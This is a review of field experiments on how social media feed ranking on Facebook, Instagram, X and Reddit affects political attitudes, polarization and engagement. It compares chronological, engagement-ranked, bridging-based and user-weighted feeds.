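*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and left others on the usual ranking. The experiment was part of a collaboration between academics and Meta. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

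The participants were heavy users. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that those who kept the usual ranking spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed cut their time by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that people on the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, which also rank for engagement, so some participants partly replaced one engagement-ranked feed with another.

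The chronological feed also changed what people saw on Facebook:

| Kind of content | Average share of the feed | Change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% |

Despite these changes, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarization, in their division over political issues or in their political knowledge.

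The collaboration ran two more experiments on Facebook, with similar results. In one, researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds, which cut the political news they saw by more than half. Those people knew less about the news afterwards but were no less polarised. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), involved 23,377 users and reduced posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes.

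These null results have several possible explanations. Three months may be too short to change attitudes people have held for years, and people get political news from many other places. Politics also made up less than a sixth of the Facebook feed, even after the chronological feed had increased its share.

### Problems with the comparison

Critics have questioned both of the feeds that Guess and colleagues compared. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the time of the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes altered the comparison group's feed, and the original paper did not report them.

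Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during this period. The ranked feed in the experiment contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut such content by 24% throughout the experiment, a feed with the ordinary ranking would have contained only about 22% less (0.59 ÷ 0.76 = 0.78). This calculation is rough because the fall began in November, well after the experiment had started, and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It still suggests that Facebook's usual ranking limited misinformation less than it appeared to in the experiment.

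The chronological feed also has problems. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that Facebook's supply of posts makes sense only when ranked. A chronological feed includes every post from every page and group a person has joined, and gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Guess and colleagues therefore compared a feed that Facebook had temporarily cleaned up with one that people used much less. Their null result provides little evidence about how people would respond to a ranking with a better objective.

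Meta also influenced which questions the collaboration asked. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's ranking on as well as off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did not need the platform's permission for their experiment, because in 2023 X let users choose between its ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed. That summer, the researchers recruited active American users, paid them to use one feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and surveyed 4,965 of them at the end. About 85% said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

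Before the experiment, 76% of these people had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. This let Gauthier and colleagues test the effect of switching the ranking on, which the Meta studies had not done. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, they compared those given the ranked feed with those given the chronological one. They made the same comparison among the 3,759 who began on the ranked feed.

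The effects are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are significant at the 5% level:

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
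| All views on policy and current news | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching on the ranking moved people's opinions to the right on several current issues, without changing their party loyalty or feelings about the two parties. The change came mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

A browser extension recorded what both the chronological and ranked feeds would show some of the participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feed had more entertainment and more posts from political activists, but the share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

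### Why switching it off did not undo the change

The difference between the two directions is unlikely to be due to chance. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, overall political attitudes would have moved by −0.12 instead of +0.02, a gap about three times its standard error.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the ranking changes whom people follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept the accounts they already had. A made-up example shows how this could produce the asymmetry:

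| Feed history | Share of posts from conservative activists |
|---|---|
| Has always used the chronological feed | 10% |
| Uses the ranked feed | 16% |
| Used the ranked feed, followed some activists it showed, then returned to the chronological feed | 14% |

Switching the ranking on raises the share by six percentage points, but switching it off lowers it by only two. An experiment that only switched the ranking off would show a small effect and could easily miss the lasting effect.

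The data fit this account fairly well. After the experiment, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants saw or would have seen. Those of people who had switched the ranking on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed chronological. The unadjusted survey answers also follow the expected pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Switched to chronological | Ranked throughout |
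|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought investigating Trump was unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |

The three groups that had used the ranked feed, before or during the experiment, gave similar answers. The group that had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from all three.

Another explanation is that different kinds of people choose different feeds. X uses the ranked feed by default, so the people who began on the chronological one had chosen it. They were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on these traits, but people who want more control over their feed may still react differently to a change in it. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranking on and then off again, which would be the most direct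 test of whether its effects last.

If the researchers are right, the null result from Facebook is easier to understand. Most participants there had used a ranked feed for years, and a chronological feed still shows posts from every account they had come to follow. Leaving a platform removes those posts too, and Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier experiment, in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018, did reduce political polarization.

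### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between whole feeds changes many things at once, so Gauthier and colleagues could not say which part of X's ranking affected people's views. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content in the feed. Their browser extension intercepted the For You feed and sent it to a language model, which scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four signs counted as hostile.

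In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed one of two parallel experiments. Their feeds were unaltered for the first three days. For the next week, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of some participants in one experiment and added hostile posts to the feeds of some participants in the other. A comparison group in each experiment kept X's own ranking.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
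|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

All these effects are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-point rise could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 points. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Piccardi and colleagues say the changes in warmth are equivalent to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. This comparison makes the changes sound more durable than the evidence supports, because the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended.

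Adding 23% more hostile posts had about as much effect as removing 91% of them, which is odd. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and agreed with the reader's politics, so they may have been more provocative than the posts X had already selected. The estimates may also be too imprecise to compare.

The experiment is good evidence that the content a feed selects can affect how people feel about their political opponents. It is weaker evidence that engagement ranking is to blame. In these data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Milli and colleagues had found that Twitter's ranking did amplify partisan hostility, so the two studies seem to differ on how much engagement ranking rewards hostile posts.

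### Ranking for common ground

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether promoting better posts could have a similar effect over a longer period. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two rankers of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied the rankers to Facebook, X and Reddit for people in the United States. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept each platform's own ranking.

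Most of the rankers used some form of bridging, which means favouring content that appeals to people on different sides of a divide. One way to measure this is to predict how much each side would value a post and take the lower of the two scores:

| Post | Democrats' score | Republicans' score | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack on a Republican senator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
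| News of repairs to a rural hospital | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average treats these invented posts as equals, whereas the bridging score favours the hospital. Another way is to look for qualities such as curiosity and compassion in the writing itself. The five rankers were:

- **Uprank Bridging**, which promoted posts and comments that showed reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect or curiosity, according to classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit
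- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic**, which also demoted insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage
- **Challenging Stereotypes**, which replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradicted stereotypes of the parties, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration
- **Diverse Approval**, which replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value
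- **Add News**, which inserted relevant stories from 95 reliable news organisations of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed

The second ranker's score was roughly

score = bridging − ½ × divisive rhetoric − ½ × toxicity

where each term is an average of several classifiers' outputs.

Together, the rankers reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines the thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 points out of 40, but this change was not significant at the 5% level.

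The result for the whole index is significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the index is one of ten main outcomes the researchers had planned to examine. The result would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. But all five rankers moved the index in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues found a similar change using another method, so a small real effect seems more likely than a chance result.

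The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other side, knowledge of the news, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. It measured news knowledge by asking people whether recent headlines were true, and even Add News did not significantly improve their answers.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Both inserted posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that people found some of these posts unpleasant or missed the ones they replaced.

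### Small doses and missing participants

The effects were small partly because the extension controlled only a small part of what people saw. It worked on desktop computers, but participants could still open the same platforms on their phones. On average, people spent less than six minutes a day on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit where the extension worked. By contrast, participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had agreed to use only the web version of X, and had it open in a browser for an average of 44 minutes a day. The effect might be several times larger if a platform changed the feed on every device, though nobody has shown that it grows in proportion to the time spent.

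Recruitment and attrition also limit how far the results apply to the public. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find about 17,000 who would install the extension. Of these, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and met the conditions for inclusion, but only 3,739 answered the final survey. People left at similar rates whichever ranking they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the participants were all people who used social media on a computer and would let researchers alter their feeds for a small payment, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

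Attrition is less of a concern in Gauthier and colleagues' study. People who had to change feeds dropped out slightly more often than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the main results held after the researchers accounted for this.

### How far ranking changes people

The null results from Facebook and the small effect that Stray and colleagues found may be compatible. If researchers only compare two groups at the end of an experiment, they need about 17,000 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. Asking participants the same questions beforehand can cut that number by more than half, but even a large study could miss an effect this small. The Facebook studies are strong evidence against the idea that three months of a different feed would transform people's politics, but much weaker evidence that ranking has no effect on their feelings.

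Effects may also depend on the platform. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the effect on polarization fell by almost half and was no longer significant. This could be because the sample was smaller, or because X has more political material for a new ranking to change.

Ranking seems to influence what people think about current events more than which party they support or how they feel about the other one. This is plausible, since many people have been loyal to a party for decades but may have only a loose opinion about a new criminal investigation. The influence can also last if people follow new accounts, which X's formula rewards.

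None of these experiments shows user tampering, because none tested whether the ranking would select different posts if altering people's views did not help meet its objective. They also did not measure whether the people exposed to a ranking became easier to predict, as Freitas-Groff had proposed.

### Whether a better objective costs engagement

Removing engagement ranking substantially reduces the time users spend on a platform, as it did at Meta, where time spent fell by about a fifth. Adjusting the ranking has a much smaller effect, though the evidence on its size is mixed.

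Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their study was too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter to a company. People whose feeds had fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of the posts they saw and liked 4.15%, while the comparison group reshared 0.74% and liked 4.96%. If those differences were real, resharing would have fallen by 38% and liking by 16%. Adding hostile posts was associated with more resharing and liking.

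Stray and colleagues had enough data to detect smaller changes. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level:

| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes per day) | X (minutes per day) | Reddit (minutes per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
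| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Stray and colleagues report main figures for the change in time spent of −0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, −0.20 on Reddit and +0.32 on X. They present these as averages over all five rankers, but the figures are almost identical to the results for the first two rankers alone. A simple average of the five would be only about +0.13 minutes on X, because Diverse Approval sharply reduced use there.

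Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic had the best overall results. It reduced polarization, did not significantly worsen people's experiences and increased time on X by about 16%, though it reduced time on Facebook by about 7%. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. It seems that X, at least, could have improved on both.

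That conclusion is limited because the two Uprank rankers only reordered posts that the platform had already chosen, partly for their predicted engagement. The experiment shows that, when reordering posts, a company can add another objective without losing much usage, and may even gain some, but it doesn't show what would happen if the company stopped using engagement to choose the posts.

Challenging Stereotypes shows that engagement can rise while people report worse experiences. The ranker increased time on X, and likes, shares and other recorded actions there rose by about 0.8 a day from an average of roughly two. Yet the same people reported worse experiences across the platforms. The ranker would have easily passed a launch test on X that counted only time and reactions.

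### Letting users set the weights

In all these experiments, researchers decided what the feed should promote. The system described in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* gives that decision to the user. It uses Schwartz's 19 basic values, the same list that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The score is then

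score = Σ (user's weight for a value × the post's rating for that value)

Suppose someone sets the weights to 1 for caring, −0.5 for wealth and zero for everything else. A post about volunteers that rates 5 for caring and 0 for wealth scores 5. A post about a millionaire's gift to charity that rates 4 for caring and 6 for wealth scores 1, so it appears lower.

The researchers first tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one value they held strongly. They re-ranked posts from the X feeds of 141 people in this way and showed each person the new feed beside the original, without saying which was which. People picked the right feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They always recognised a feed ranked for connection to nature, but did no better than chance with one ranked for avoiding upsetting others.

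In a second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Their feeds became harder to recognise as they adjusted more values, though this effect levelled off. This is a practical problem for giving users detailed control, because people can't easily correct their settings if they can't tell what those settings have done.

The studies did not test whether people preferred these feeds over time, used the platform more or less, or changed their opinions. User-set weights might not reduce polarization, since some people may want a feed full of attacks on their opponents. Researchers could test these effects by combining the sliders with a browser extension and, for several months, giving a random half of participants the feed they had asked for.

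### What happens when everyone gets the new ranking

These experiments assigned feeds to individuals, so they did not measure how creators would respond to a change in ranking. Milli and colleagues make this point about the experiment on Facebook and Instagram, and platforms' launch tests have the same limitation. If the Polish party was right to blame Facebook for the party's own negative posts, creators' responses could have a larger effect than the one the experiments measured.

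The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so people on Facebook's chronological feed still saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed and shared. The two groups were therefore more alike than they would be if the whole platform changed, and the experiment probably understates how much ranking affects what people see.

Stray and colleagues expect bridging to work better if a platform adopts it for everyone. They cite evidence that less polarised people like and share less polarising posts, which would improve their friends' feeds as well. Creators who wanted a large audience would also have a reason to write more constructively.

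But creators could learn to game the classifiers instead. A party might put an attack inside a touching personal story because the classifiers reward personal stories, much as people on Facebook once exploited one-word comments. Nobody in the experiment was trying to game the classifiers, so they may have performed better than they would after a full launch.

Platforms could measure these responses by assigning rankings to whole communities instead of individuals. For example, a company could randomly choose which countries or language groups get a new ranking six months before the rest, then compare what people post as well as what they see. With only a few dozen groups to compare, it could detect only fairly large effects.
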